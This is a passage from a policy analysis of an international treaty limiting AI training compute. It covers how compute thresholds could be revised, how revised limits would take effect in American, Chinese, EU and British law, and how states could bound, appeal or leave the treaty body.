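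The comparison favours exemptions that name a use, set an amount and expire after a year. Scher and colleagues' draft is looser. Subject to a council veto, the technical body may authorise runs above the prohibition threshold for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. The draft sets no maximum size or expiry date for these runs. Officials could relax the ban considerably by approving more of them, even if the thresholds stayed the same.

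Exemptions are also riskier for AI than for a pesticide. A medical model still exists after its exemption expires, and someone might retrain it for other purposes, whereas methyl bromide is used up once a grower applies it to a strawberry field. Inspectors would have to check the model's stated use, its training data and its general abilities once trained, then control who could copy it. With those safeguards, an exemption for one medical project would still be much safer than raising the limit for every developer.

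### The 2020 vote on cannabis

The UN drug conventions show that an ordinary vote can make a list less strict. In 1961 governments put cannabis in both Schedule I and Schedule IV of the Single Convention. Schedule IV is for drugs they considered especially dangerous and of little medical use. The World Health Organization's drug experts did not fully review this classification until 2018. In January 2019 the organisation recommended removing cannabis from Schedule IV.

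On 2 December 2020 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs adopted only one of six recommendations on cannabis, by 27 votes to 25 with one abstention. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so governments still had to restrict it to medical and scientific purposes.

The vote is an argument for a two-way power tied to independent expert advice, because the commission could act on new medical evidence without amending the convention. But it also shows how little agreement a simple majority requires. Under a two-thirds rule, the change would have needed 35 of the 52 votes cast for or against. The United States voted for the change, while China and Russia voted against it.

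A narrow majority was tolerable for cannabis because the change was small and reversible, and because the convention lets any country keep stricter controls at home. Under a compute treaty, a country could keep its own limit at 10^23 FLOP after a two-vote majority had raised the international one, but that would not protect it from a model trained abroad. The 59-year wait for a change suggests scheduling expert reviews that can recommend a higher or lower limit, but raising the limit should require a much larger majority that includes both leading AI powers.

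## Giving a revised limit force in national law

A vote in a treaty body binds governments, but most of the developers it is meant to stop are companies, which are bound by national law. Suppose a council lowers the prohibition threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP and the new limit binds the United States internationally on 1 June. If American law still contains the old figure, a company in Texas can lawfully start a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 2 June. On 10,000 H100s at full rated speed, the run would take about 14 hours. The United States would then be in breach of the treaty, even if no American official had the power to stop the run.

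Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own law to excuse breaching a revised limit. MIRI's drafts also let other parties respond to a forbidden training run with force as a last resort. A simplified procedure for revising the limit therefore needs a matching procedure in each country's law.

### Self-executing treaties and dynamic incorporation

A treaty provision is self-executing if courts can enforce it without a further statute. *Self-Execution and Treaty Duality* (Bradley, 2009) traces the American version of this idea to Foster v. Neilson, an 1829 Supreme Court case. Provisions that are not self-executing still bind the United States internationally, but they need implementing legislation, a statute that turns the government's promise into rules for people and companies. A compute limit would almost certainly need such a statute, because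 the prevailing view among American lawyers is that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself.

An implementing statute can copy the treaty as it stood on a particular date, or it can adopt the treaty's limit as revised from time to time, which lawyers call dynamic incorporation. Suppose the treaty limit is 10^24 FLOP on 1 January 2027 and the treaty body later cuts it to 10^23. If Congress had banned runs above "the treaty limit as of 1 January 2027", the American limit would stay at 10^24, whereas a ban on runs above "the limit in force under the treaty" would tighten to 10^23 on the day the treaty's limit did.

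The United States uses dynamic incorporation for pollution from ships. Its statute defines MARPOL to include amendments that have entered into force for the United States, and makes it a felony to knowingly violate MARPOL. But MARPOL lets a government reject a change to an annex, so the State Department can keep an unwanted rule out of American law. It could not do that under a compute treaty without opt-outs.

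### NRDC v. EPA

The leading American ruling on a treaty body's decisions is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules. The case concerned exemptions from the Montreal Protocol's ban on methyl bromide.

In March 2004 the parties approved an American exemption for 2005 and capped how much of it could come from new production. They also called for users to take all feasible steps to reduce their needs, and for governments to take existing stocks into account. In December the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that allowed new production up to the cap. Existing stocks appeared to be at least as large as the whole exemption, but the agency did not subtract all of them, and it let people without an exemption use them.

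The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a campaign group, argued that the rule was illegal. The Clean Air Act allows exemptions only "to the extent consistent with" the Protocol, and under the Protocol the parties decide what is exempt. NRDC concluded that the parties' decisions limit what EPA may do under American law.

All three judges disagreed. Judge Randolph wrote that if the decisions were law, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. Either would raise serious constitutional questions. American courts prefer to read statutes to avoid such questions, so the judges treated the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce through negotiation.

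The judges also relied on the Protocol's text, which does not suggest that domestic courts must enforce the decisions. It contains no detailed conditions for exemptions, so the judges thought the parties had filled a gap in the treaty rather than interpreted it. Randolph compared the situation to a treaty on saving fuel whose members later agreed to a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. He argued that nobody would think their agreement had changed American law. The judges added that the parties met again after EPA issued its rule and did not complain about it.

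The ruling did not bar Congress from adopting a treaty body's decisions. Judge Edwards agreed with the result but emphasised that the ruling was narrow. In his view, the case depended on the Protocol saying nothing about domestic courts and containing no ambiguous term that the decisions could clarify. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a commentary published a week later, questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments.

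The D.C. Circuit also initially dismissed NRDC's case because the group had not shown that the rule would harm its members. The court changed its mind after seeing new estimates that the rule gave each person a lifetime skin cancer risk of between 1 in 129,000 and 1 in 200,000, which implied two to four cases among the group's nearly half a million members. A group that sued over an unlawful training run would have no comparable figure, because nobody can calculate the risk that one model will cause a catastrophe. An implementing statute should therefore not depend on private lawsuits for enforcement.

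### Adjustments under the Clean Air Act

The judges did not decide whether the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, which tighten its numerical limits, are law in the United States. Both sides agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments. The Clean Air Act treats adjustments differently from those decisions. Its definition of the Protocol includes "adjustments adopted by the Parties", and it requires EPA to issue a stricter schedule when the parties speed up a phase-out. If the act and the Protocol conflict, the stricter one governs.

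A company could argue that binding adjustments raise the same constitutional problem, because the Senate does not approve them either. The dispute may never have reached a court because EPA turns adjustments into its own regulations. A company that exceeds its allowance breaks an American regulation, so no judge has to decide whether the parties' vote was law.

This safeguard takes time. In December 1993, EPA published its rule for the faster phase-outs agreed in Copenhagen, more than a year after the meeting and nearly three months after the adjustments had become binding internationally. In December 2009, it finished its main rule on the HCFC cuts agreed in September 2007, about 27 months later but just before the next reduction was due.

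Congress can also stop national law from following later changes to a treaty. When it amended the Clean Air Act's provisions on methyl bromide in 1998, it told EPA to adopt a schedule no stricter than the Protocol's schedule as of 21 October that year. If the parties had later agreed on an earlier end date, EPA could not have adopted it under that provision without a new statute.

### Medellín v. Texas

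Two years after the NRDC ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court addressed a similar question about an international court in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). In 2004 the International Court of Justice had found that the United States failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners of their right to contact their consulate, and ruled that American courts should reconsider their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused to reopen the case of José Medellín, who was on death row.

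The Supreme Court sided with Texas. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's judgments. The majority read these words as a promise that governments would act in future, not as an instruction to judges. It also held that only Congress, not the president acting alone, could turn a treaty that was not self-executing into domestic law. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of an obligation its president had tried to meet.

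A compute treaty in which parties "undertake to comply" with new limits would be open to the same reading. Stronger wording might help, but the Senate often attaches a declaration that a treaty is not self-executing. A statute would be a dependable route, since the U.S. Supreme Court accepted in its ruling that Congress can implement such treaties that way.

### American laws that follow international lists

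Changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules reach American companies mainly through Commerce Department regulations, which reproduce the schedules and set out which chemicals a company must declare. When the OPCW adds a chemical, the department has to amend its regulations before companies have a clear duty to report it. This delay matters less than it would for a compute limit, because a 1998 statute already makes it a crime to use an unlisted chemical as a weapon.

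American drug law comes closer to what a compute treaty needs. If the 1961 drug convention obliges the United States to control a substance, the Controlled Substances Act requires the attorney general to issue an order controlling it. The attorney general can skip the scientific findings and lengthy procedure that a new listing normally requires, but chooses which of the American schedules to use. Congress thus agreed in advance to carry out an international commission's listing decisions, though each one still needs an order from an American official.

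The act also lets the attorney general control a dangerous new drug temporarily, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that power in 1991. For a compute treaty's 30-day emergency limit to be useful, American law would need to grant a similar power. If the Commerce Department took three months to issue a rule, the emergency limit would expire before any company had to obey it.

Claussen studied more than three thousand international agreements made by federal agencies and found that Congress often authorises agencies to negotiate but almost never says how to carry out the results. Agencies then improvise, but they could not safely do so with a ban on training runs, because no federal statute expressly lets an agency impose one.

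### Nondelegation after 2025

The nondelegation doctrine limits how much lawmaking power Congress can give away. Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment on the latest major case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

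The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" contributions from companies but had set no maximum. The justices upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. They reasoned that "sufficient" sets both a minimum and a maximum, and that the statute specified who should benefit and which services qualified.

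Congress could give similar guidance on compute without setting every future limit itself. It might tell the Commerce Department to set the limit low enough to prevent the training of models above a described level of capability, but no lower than necessary. An instruction to adopt "an appropriate limit" would be easier to challenge in court. The majority and Justice Gorsuch's dissent agree that a broader power needs more guidance, and the power to ban a large industry's most advanced products is broad.

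The ruling also addresses calculations by an outside body. A private company calculates the fund's expected costs, and the FCC uses the results to set the contribution rate. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed this because the company's figures have no effect until the agency approves them, even if it does so readily. By analogy, a treaty body could calculate a new compute limit if an American official had to adopt it. A statute under which the limit took effect unless the official objected would be riskier. The FCC's rate also counts as approved if the agency doesn't change it within 14 days, but by then the agency has already reviewed the figures and set the rate.

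Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately that the doctrine has even less force in national security and foreign policy. He also argued that giving power to an agency the president cannot control raises serious constitutional problems. His reasoning supports putting the Commerce Department in charge rather than an independent commission. But that choice would leave a president who might dislike the treaty in control of the limit. A court could also decide that a ban on American companies training models at home is mainly domestic regulation rather than national security or foreign policy.

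A more recent case suggests that such phase-out schemes can survive a court challenge. In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit (2025) rejected a claim that Congress had given EPA too much power to divide HFC allowances among companies. On 22 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*. But Congress had written the HFC phase-down schedule into the statute, so the case did not test whether a foreign vote could change it.

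### The dispute over international delegation

The law professor Curtis Bradley has argued since 2003 that courts should presume the decisions of international bodies are not self-executing, so that the United States can take part in those bodies while Congress decides whether their decisions apply at home. A comment in Opinio Juris' *Bradley Book Symposium* (2013) agrees that this approach can handle most, though not all, delegations of authority to international bodies.

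Another law professor, Edward Swaine, made a qualified defence of international delegation in 2004. He accepted that it differs from ordinary lawmaking, because no single country can control a body with many members and a treaty is hard to undo. But he thought these features could help spread power and restrain the national government, which is one of the constitution's aims. A compute treaty would do this if it stopped the president from exempting a military laboratory. The benefit would be smaller under Scher and colleagues' later draft, which would let the American government veto any cut.

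*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that courts should treat delegation to international bodies the same way as domestic delegation. It warns that stricter review could prevent countries from solving shared problems. Critics answer that Americans have little control over international bodies. Some critics would accept delegations approved by treaty, which requires two-thirds of the Senate, but not those approved only by an ordinary statute.

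Bradley's approach is weak in practice because it relies on Congress to act. Daugirdas (2013), in *Bradley Book Symposium*, compares three ways Congress could do so. It could pass a new statute for every decision, which she thinks would put the United States in breach whenever Congress failed to pass one. It could commit itself in advance to all of an institution's decisions, but the NRDC ruling casts doubt on this, wrongly in her view. Or it could authorise the executive to adopt each decision without requiring it to. This last option is the safest under current case law, though Daugirdas warns that it would shift power from Congress to the president.

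For a compute limit, the last option has another drawback. A president could keep American companies under the old limit by refusing to adopt a cut, without vetoing it in the treaty's council or leaving the treaty. Congress could make refusal harder by requiring a decision within 30 days and published reasons. It could also follow drug law by requiring the official to carry out the treaty obligation and letting the official decide only the details, but a company would probably challenge that in court.

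### China

China's constitution has no general rule on whether treaties bind companies directly. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important agreements, and the State Council, the central government's executive, approves many others. Ministries then usually issue or revise a domestic list. In June 2020, the month the Novichok additions became binding, the industry ministry published a new national list of controlled chemicals. In October 2021, less than two months after the Kigali Amendment took effect for China, the authorities added HFCs to the national list of substances controlled under the Montreal Protocol.

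China is much slower when its legislature must approve a change. The Standing Committee took until August 2013 to approve the addition of nine chemicals to the Stockholm Convention, which the parties had agreed in May 2009. To avoid this delay, a compute treaty would have to make clear that new limits bind China without another ratification.

The State Council could let a ministry set the compute limit by regulation and fine companies that exceed it. Only the legislature can create a crime, so prison sentences would need a law passed beforehand. Officials could also act before any rule is published by telling the few companies able to train at this scale to stop. That would be fast, but foreign governments would have no published text confirming the order.

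### The European Union and Britain

EU law is more open to the decisions of treaty bodies. In a 1990 case about a Turkish worker named Sevince, the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts can directly apply such decisions when the decisions are clear and unconditional. But it recognised that officials may be unable to enforce an unpublished decision against a private person, so the EU would still want a published law in order to fine a developer.

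Under Article 218(9) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU sets its position before a treaty body votes on an act with legal effects. The Commission proposes the position, and the Council, made up of national governments, adopts it. The European Parliament is informed but has no vote. Changes to the international treaty's institutional framework fall outside this procedure and require fuller approval.

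The EU's regulation on persistent chemicals connects this procedure to domestic law. If the Council has backed a new listing under Article 218(9), the Commission can add the chemical to the regulation's annexes by delegated act, which it can also use to change the AI Act's threshold. The parties to the Stockholm Convention listed PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings, in May 2019. The EU's ban took effect in July 2020, before the listing became binding internationally.

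A compute treaty might not fit this model. If only the United States and China sat on its council, the EU would have no vote on a new limit and might not have supported it. It would need a law that applied to limits it had not helped to set. National security also remains a matter for member states, so a limit on military training runs would probably require separate laws in countries such as France.

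In Britain, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates. Under a 2010 act, the government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can delay ratification. The act excludes decisions made under a treaty unless they amend it, and Parliament's power applies only when ratification is needed. A simplified revision would therefore avoid this parliamentary check.

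Parliament can approve later changes to a treaty in advance, as it has done for shipping. Since 2015, ministers have been able to write regulations that refer to a shipping convention "as modified from time to time". Under such a regulation, companies must obey a change to the convention once it takes effect for Britain, even if ministers make no new regulation. Parliament could do the same for limits on training compute, because no British court can strike down an act for delegating too much power.

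### From 10^24 to 10^23 in three capitals

Suppose a developer in each of the three largest jurisdictions plans a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the limit is cut from 10^24 to 10^23 as in the earlier example. The table shows what must happen before the run breaks domestic law. Times are counted from the treaty body's decision and are rough estimates based on the examples above.

| Place | Step that makes the run illegal | If officials already have authority | If they do not |
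|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | The Commerce Department publishes a final rule | A few weeks without public comment; 12 to 27 months at EPA's pace | Congress must pass a statute; no reliable estimate |
| Beijing | A ministry revises its rule or list | One to three months | Several months to more than four years |
| Brussels | The Commission adopts a delegated act and nobody objects | About 5 to 14 months | Two to three years for a new regulation |

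A US agency normally publishes a proposed rule, collects comments for a month or two, revises the text and waits another 30 days before the rule takes effect. Congress could exempt compute limits from most of this process, as it does for export controls. The Commerce Department's October 2022 export controls on chips took effect within two weeks of their release. A company could still ask a judge to suspend a new limit while a lawsuit continued.

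If China had a seat on the treaty's council, its government would consider the cut before the vote, so the ministry could prepare its rule in advance. In the EU, the delegated act would normally face an objection period like the one for the AI Act's threshold. Some EU laws contain an urgency procedure that lets a delegated act apply immediately but requires the Commission to repeal it if the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects. With that procedure, the EU could act in weeks.

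If Beijing took two months and Washington took 13, American companies could lawfully train with ten times as much compute as their Chinese rivals for 11 months. China would have good reason to delay its own rule until the American one was ready. After 13 months at g = 6, training would be about seven times as efficient as on the day of the decision. A treaty could reduce this mistrust by requiring each party, before joining, to deposit a copy of its implementing law and prove that officials can change the limit within a fixed time.

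### Comparing the drafting remedies

Advance statutory authority is the most dependable remedy in all three places. Legislators approve the purpose, procedure and penalties once, and officials then adopt each new limit. Dynamic incorporation removes the need for officials to act each time and suits Britain well, but in the United States it risks the objection raised in the NRDC case. American drafters could combine the two by having the Commerce Department adopt each new limit in a short order, published on the day of the international decision and taking effect when the treaty limit does.

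Legislators may want a chance to stop a particular cut. The EU lets Parliament or the Council block a delegated act, but the US Congress cannot give either of its chambers the same power. In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber cancel the attorney general's decision not to deport someone. Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

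Congress can still delay a new limit for 30 days and use that time to pass a joint resolution against it. The president could veto the resolution, so opponents would usually need two-thirds of each chamber. At g = 6, a 30-day wait makes the limit about 16% too loose, and a 60-day wait about 34%. These errors are small enough to accept for routine cuts, but an emergency limit should take effect immediately and be reviewed afterwards.

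Provisional application lets states follow a treaty or an amendment before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows it, and the Kigali Amendment expressly let parties apply its controls early. Syria provisionally applied the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 during the month before its membership took effect. The method is useful when an amendment needs ratification, such as one that replaces compute with a different measure of capability. But it binds governments, so a president could enforce the new rule against companies only under powers Congress had already granted.

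Provisional application can also leave doubt about what a country has accepted. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments, but never ratified it. Instead, Russia applied the treaty provisionally, to the extent that Russian law allowed. In 2014 arbitrators nevertheless ordered Russia to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion, and the parties argued for years in the Dutch courts over whether Russian law had permitted provisional application. A compute treaty should require each state to declare in advance which limits its officials can enforce provisionally.

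A permit system could avoid much of the delay. National law could require a permit for any training run above 10^22 FLOP and oblige officials to refuse permits for runs above the treaty limit in force at the time. On the day the limit fell to 10^23, an American official could refuse the run of 5 × 10^23 without first issuing a new regulation. The developer could challenge the refusal but would have to wait for the result before training.

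Permits would not help if the treaty body lowered the monitoring threshold itself, because runs below the old threshold would not need one. Legislators could allow for this by requiring permits for all runs of at least 10^21 FLOP and automatically approving those below the treaty's threshold. As the threshold fell, officials could end automatic approval for the runs it now covered, and they would need a new rule only if it dropped below 10^21 FLOP.

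## Limits on the body's power that keep states in control

If national law follows the treaty limit automatically, a decision by the treaty body can make a company's training run illegal within days. Before they ratify, governments will want to know how much the body can change the limit and how they could block a change.

### What states gain and lose by delegating

*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) defines delegation as two or more states giving an international body authority to decide or act. It separates regulatory authority, which includes changing a treaty's annexes, from legislative authority, which includes amending the treaty itself. Lowering the prohibition threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP would be regulatory. The later MIRI draft lets the United States and China rewrite any article for every party. That power would be legislative, a kind of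 delegation Bradley and Kelley call relatively rare.

*When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos, 2008) found that almost half of international agreements delegate something, most often dispute settlement. Yet *The Myth of International Delegation* (Guzman and Landsidle, 2008) argues that meaningful delegations of sovereignty are extremely rare. Both can be right, because a tribunal that hears an occasional dispute takes little power from a government. A body that could lower the legal limits on a major industry every year would take much more.

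States would gain speed, expertise and credibility in return. According to Fitzmaurice (2023), states created conferences of parties after 1972 to manage environmental treaties more efficiently and flexibly. A compute body would also see declared training runs from every country, whereas each government mostly knows about its own companies. Bradley and Kelley argue that a promise is more believable when an outside body monitors it. But a government that can veto every cut to the limits has promised rather little, so keeping more control would make its promise less reassuring to rivals.

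Bradley and Kelley list the burdens of delegation as lost autonomy, compromises on policy, penalties for breaking the rules, and money and staff. They consider these burdens especially heavy when states delegate on security. The same rule can require some states to give up much more than others. The Dominican Republic and Iran may accept the same nuclear restrictions, but only Iran gives up something it might otherwise do. Likewise, under a tenfold cut in the compute limit, the United States would give up a great deal and a country with no AI developers almost nothing.

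Hathaway (2008) recounts that some American scholars, sometimes called the New Sovereigntists, see international law as a threat to sovereignty. Bradley and Kelley reply that making binding agreements is one of a sovereign state's powers. That answers the objection to signing a compute treaty, but a government could still lose control of the limit after it signs.

### Who controls the body

*Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) treats international organisations as bureaucracies that states can control to varying degrees. Bradley and Kelley assess that control by looking at the precision of the mandate, oversight, decision procedures, funding and ease of exit. They note that the same body can be more independent of one state than of another, and the draft by Scher and colleagues is an extreme case of this.

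| Means of control | United States and China | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Each can veto technical changes | No veto |
| Chief official | They appoint and recall the Director-General together | No vote |
| Funding | They pay the regular budget and could withhold it | No regular contribution to withhold |
| Information | They receive everything the technical body collects | They receive what the body decides to share |
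| Exit | 12 months' notice and loss of covered clusters | The same |

The mandate is also imprecise. Bradley and Kelley consider the UN Security Council's power extensive partly because the Council can use it whenever it finds a "threat to the peace", which is a broad phrase. MIRI's proposal lets the Director-General change limits for 30 days on the basis of a "security risk", which is about as vague.

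### When consent in advance is enough

Scott argues in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* that innovations in environmental treaties have not departed significantly from the principle of consent. On that view, a state that ratifies a revision procedure has consented to its results. But a government may comply poorly with a limit it later opposes.

Helfer (2008), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, examines when states can make law without every state's consent and still expect compliance. Such lawmaking works best where each state benefits from complying whatever the others do. In other cases, binding unwilling states brings more states under the rule but doesn't change their reasons to cheat.

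A compute limit could fall into either group. Suppose a government expects a forbidden run to bring a gain of a, but to add a probability p of a catastrophe that would cost it L. Complying is the better choice if

p > a / (a + L)

If the loss is 99 times the gain, the government should comply whenever the risk p is above 1%. Leaders who share MIRI's fears would therefore not want to build superintelligence, even without a treaty. But a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, just after the limit fell to 10^23, might add a risk of only one in a million, which would deter a government only if the loss were about a million times the gain. Routine cuts to the limit will therefore tempt some governments to cheat even if they all fear superintelligence.

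In her 2002 article *COPing with Consent*, the legal scholar Jutta Brunnée argued that formal consent only partly explains why states follow the decisions of treaty conferences, and that much also depends on whether they see the process as legitimate. Her argument supports giving outvoted states a hearing and an explanation, but these would probably not persuade a government to comply if it thinks its rival is cheating.

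### Bounds on each cut

The simplest restriction is a maximum amount by which the body can cut the compute limit in one decision. This protects developers from a sudden near-total ban and lets legislatures know how far one vote can lower the limit. It also slows the body's response when training methods improve suddenly. The table shows how long the body would take, under several maximum cuts, to offset a method that makes training ten times as efficient.

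| Maximum cut | Fastest fall in a year | Decisions needed after a tenfold breakthrough | Time from first to last decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold, once a year | 3 times | 3 | 2 years |
| Tenfold, once a year | 10 times | 1 | None |
| Twofold, every three months | 16 times | 4 | 9 months |
| Threefold, every three months | 81 times | 3 | 6 months |

Halving the limit every three months would keep pace with a 16-fold gain in efficiency per year. Emergency orders could have a higher maximum cut, such as tenfold for 30 days. The maximum must also cover changes to counting rules, which can tighten a limit indirectly.

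Both MIRI drafts cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in any country, but the council can change that number itself, by majority in the earlier draft and by consensus in the later one. A cap on how far compute limits can be cut would protect states more if it were in the main treaty text and the council could not amend that text alone.

An absolute lower bound prevents repeated small cuts from extending the limits to activities that legislatures never meant to regulate. With a bound of 10^21 FLOP, the body could lower the prohibition threshold by a factor of g each year for 6.3 years at g = 3, or 2.5 years at g = 16, before it had to ask the parties for an amendment. A lower bound of one H100-equivalent on cluster size would exclude home computers from inspection.

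The parties might fail to agree on an amendment, leaving a limit that weakens every year. The bound is still worthwhile for hardware, because legislatures should decide whether private homes can be inspected. For the prohibition threshold, drafters could set a bound low enough to last about ten years and start negotiations on its successor well before then.

### Evidence, reasons and approved uses

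A treaty could require an expert panel to confirm the evidence before the council lowers the limit. This would make it harder for the council to change the limit for commercial or strategic reasons. Finke points out that governments may disagree with an expert body about which risks matter or how cautious to be, and may see its judgement as a restriction on their sovereignty. The panel should therefore confirm only what it can measure, such as how much compute is now needed to reach a fixed level of capability. It should also decide by majority, so that one expert sent by a reluctant government could not block every reduction.

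If the body published its reasons for a new threshold, outsiders could check whether it had followed the formula. Under the MIRI drafts, the technical body may give officials a summary of its test results but doesn't have to explain a new threshold. A full explanation could reveal a training method that makes small runs dangerous, so the body could instead publish just its estimate of g and the calculation.

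Protecting approved uses would stop a cut in the compute limit from closing a project that officials had already authorised, such as a medical one. Under the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an exemption for such a project needs a two-thirds vote of the council. The developer would have more security if withdrawing the exemption took the same majority. But a developer could exploit this protection by describing a general model as a medical one, so officials should be able to suspend an exemption after a failed safety test.

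An expiry date can apply to a limit or to the body's power to revise it. If a reduced limit expires, larger training runs become legal again, which is useful after a false alarm but dangerous otherwise. If the power expires after five years, the last limit stays in force and governments must decide whether the body has used its power well. Scheduled cuts should continue while they decide.

### Veto, appeal and recall

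A council veto is the surest way for a government to stop a particular cut, but it risks deadlock and protects only the states that hold a veto. Other states would need a way to appeal on the ground that the body had exceeded its mandate. Neither MIRI draft provides for such an appeal. In both, the council settles disputes, so it would be judging decisions it had approved or declined to veto.

States have won a case like this before. In 1959 the assembly of the IMO's predecessor elected a safety committee that was supposed to include the eight largest ship-owning nations. It left out Liberia and Panama, although both were among the top eight by registered tonnage. In June 1960 the International Court of Justice advised that the assembly had broken the organisation's founding convention, and the organisation later replaced the committee.

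The opinion came almost 17 months after the election. If an appeal froze a compute limit for that long, the limit would be nearly 13 times too loose at g = 6. A treaty could instead keep the new limit in force during an appeal and give a small panel of judges 30 days to rule. The judges would decide whether the body had the power it used, stayed within the maximum cut and obtained the required findings, but they would not choose their own value of g.

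If states can recall the chief official, they can remove one who ignores the mandate, but they can also punish one for unwelcome findings. In April 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, accusing him of mismanagement. He said the real reason was his attempt to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. The member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The following year an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages. A compute treaty could list the grounds for recall and require a hearing before the official is removed.

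Governments can put similar pressure on a whole organisation by withholding money, as the United States did to the United Nations in the 1990s. Bradley and Kelley write that Iran and the United States set aside money in advance for the tribunal that settles claims between them, to protect its independence. Under the later MIRI draft, only the United States and China pay for the compute body, so it needs similar protection. Staff who depended on those two governments for next year's salaries might propose only cuts that both would welcome.

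### Leaving on MIRI's terms

A government that cannot stop a cut by any of these means can still leave the treaty. Both MIRI drafts allow withdrawal after "extraordinary events" have jeopardised a country's supreme interests. This wording is standard in arms control, but the drafts add a condition that other treaties lack.

| Treaty or proposal | Notice | What a departing state must give up |
|---|---|---|
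| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Nothing |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Nothing under the treaty itself |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Nothing specified |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | Nothing |
| Montreal Protocol | 1 year, after at least four years under its limits | Nothing |
| Both MIRI drafts | 12 months | All covered clusters and equipment for making advanced chips |

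Twelve months' notice is long for an arms control treaty but not unheard of. Finke's four months would be at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 agreements. The requirement to surrender hardware is much more unusual, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found little precedent for it. During the notice period, the departing state must move its covered clusters and chip-making equipment to places the council controls, or permanently disable them. After leaving, the state could still face military action if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

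The drafters have a good reason for these terms, because under an ordinary withdrawal clause a state could build up chips while the treaty restrained its rivals, then leave and use them. The drafters also hope that disabling the hardware will make an attack on the departing state less likely.

However, the option to leave on these terms gives a major AI power little protection. If the United States objected to a cut from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP and left, it would lose the data centres that run its existing AI services as well as the larger training runs it wanted. It would lose less by staying in the treaty under almost any limit, so its continued membership would not be evidence that it agreed with the cut. A country with no covered clusters would lose little by leaving, but it would have little reason to leave.

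The body can even make withdrawal more burdensome. If it lowers the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to five, a hospital with eight H100s would have to give them up when its state withdraws, although it could have kept them under the original definition. The treaty could prevent this by applying to each withdrawing state the definition in force on the day it joined.

States might still be able to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention generally bars them from doing so unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Article 62 makes a narrow exception for a fundamental, unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. Even with a clause, governments may dispute whether an exit was valid, as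 they have with North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to withdrawal that parties could add, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. A state would keep its legal right to withdraw, but a rival could make that right worthless by disabling its clusters. A milder rule would seal a departing state's chips in a third country and return them if the treaty ended. It could also let a state keep its chips at home, sealed and inspected, if the council had amended the treaty without its agreement. Neither rule makes withdrawal both easy and safe. Consent to a compute limit therefore depends much more on the bounds that states accept when they ratify than on their freedom to leave.

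### Whether states would accept the body

Major powers may refuse to join a treaty under which others can outvote them on security. Drafters can meet this objection by giving the United States and China a veto over unscheduled cuts and by making scheduled cuts small enough to predict. A future president who dislikes a schedule that an earlier Senate approved would still be bound by it, but that constraint also makes the American promise believable to China.

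Other states may refuse to let two powers make binding decisions for them. Supporters could cite the Security Council, where 15 states make decisions that bind every UN member. But each decision needs nine votes, so the five permanent members must win over at least four others. A compute treaty could likewise require each cut to have the support of elected members as well as the consent of the two main powers. It could also require wider approval for amendments.

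Treaty wording cannot remove the imbalance of power among the states that vote. Scher and colleagues expect to persuade reluctant countries to join by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and to use economic sanctions if those offers fail. A country that joined to avoid sanctions would have legally consented, but its government might comply grudgingly. If the United States or China broke the limit, the other parties could do very little.

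States have some reason to fear that a technical body will widen its own mandate. In 1994 the committee that monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights claimed the authority to decide whether states' reservations to the treaty were valid. The United States and several other governments disputed the claim. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) finds that officials who help states design new organisations can gain discretion even when they openly oppose what the states want.

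Article II of the MIRI drafts makes this problem possible because it says the body's own activities may "elaborate" and modify the scope of dangerous AI activities. Drafters could replace that clause with a closed list and forbid the body from delegating its powers. The appeal panel could then strike down anything outside the list.

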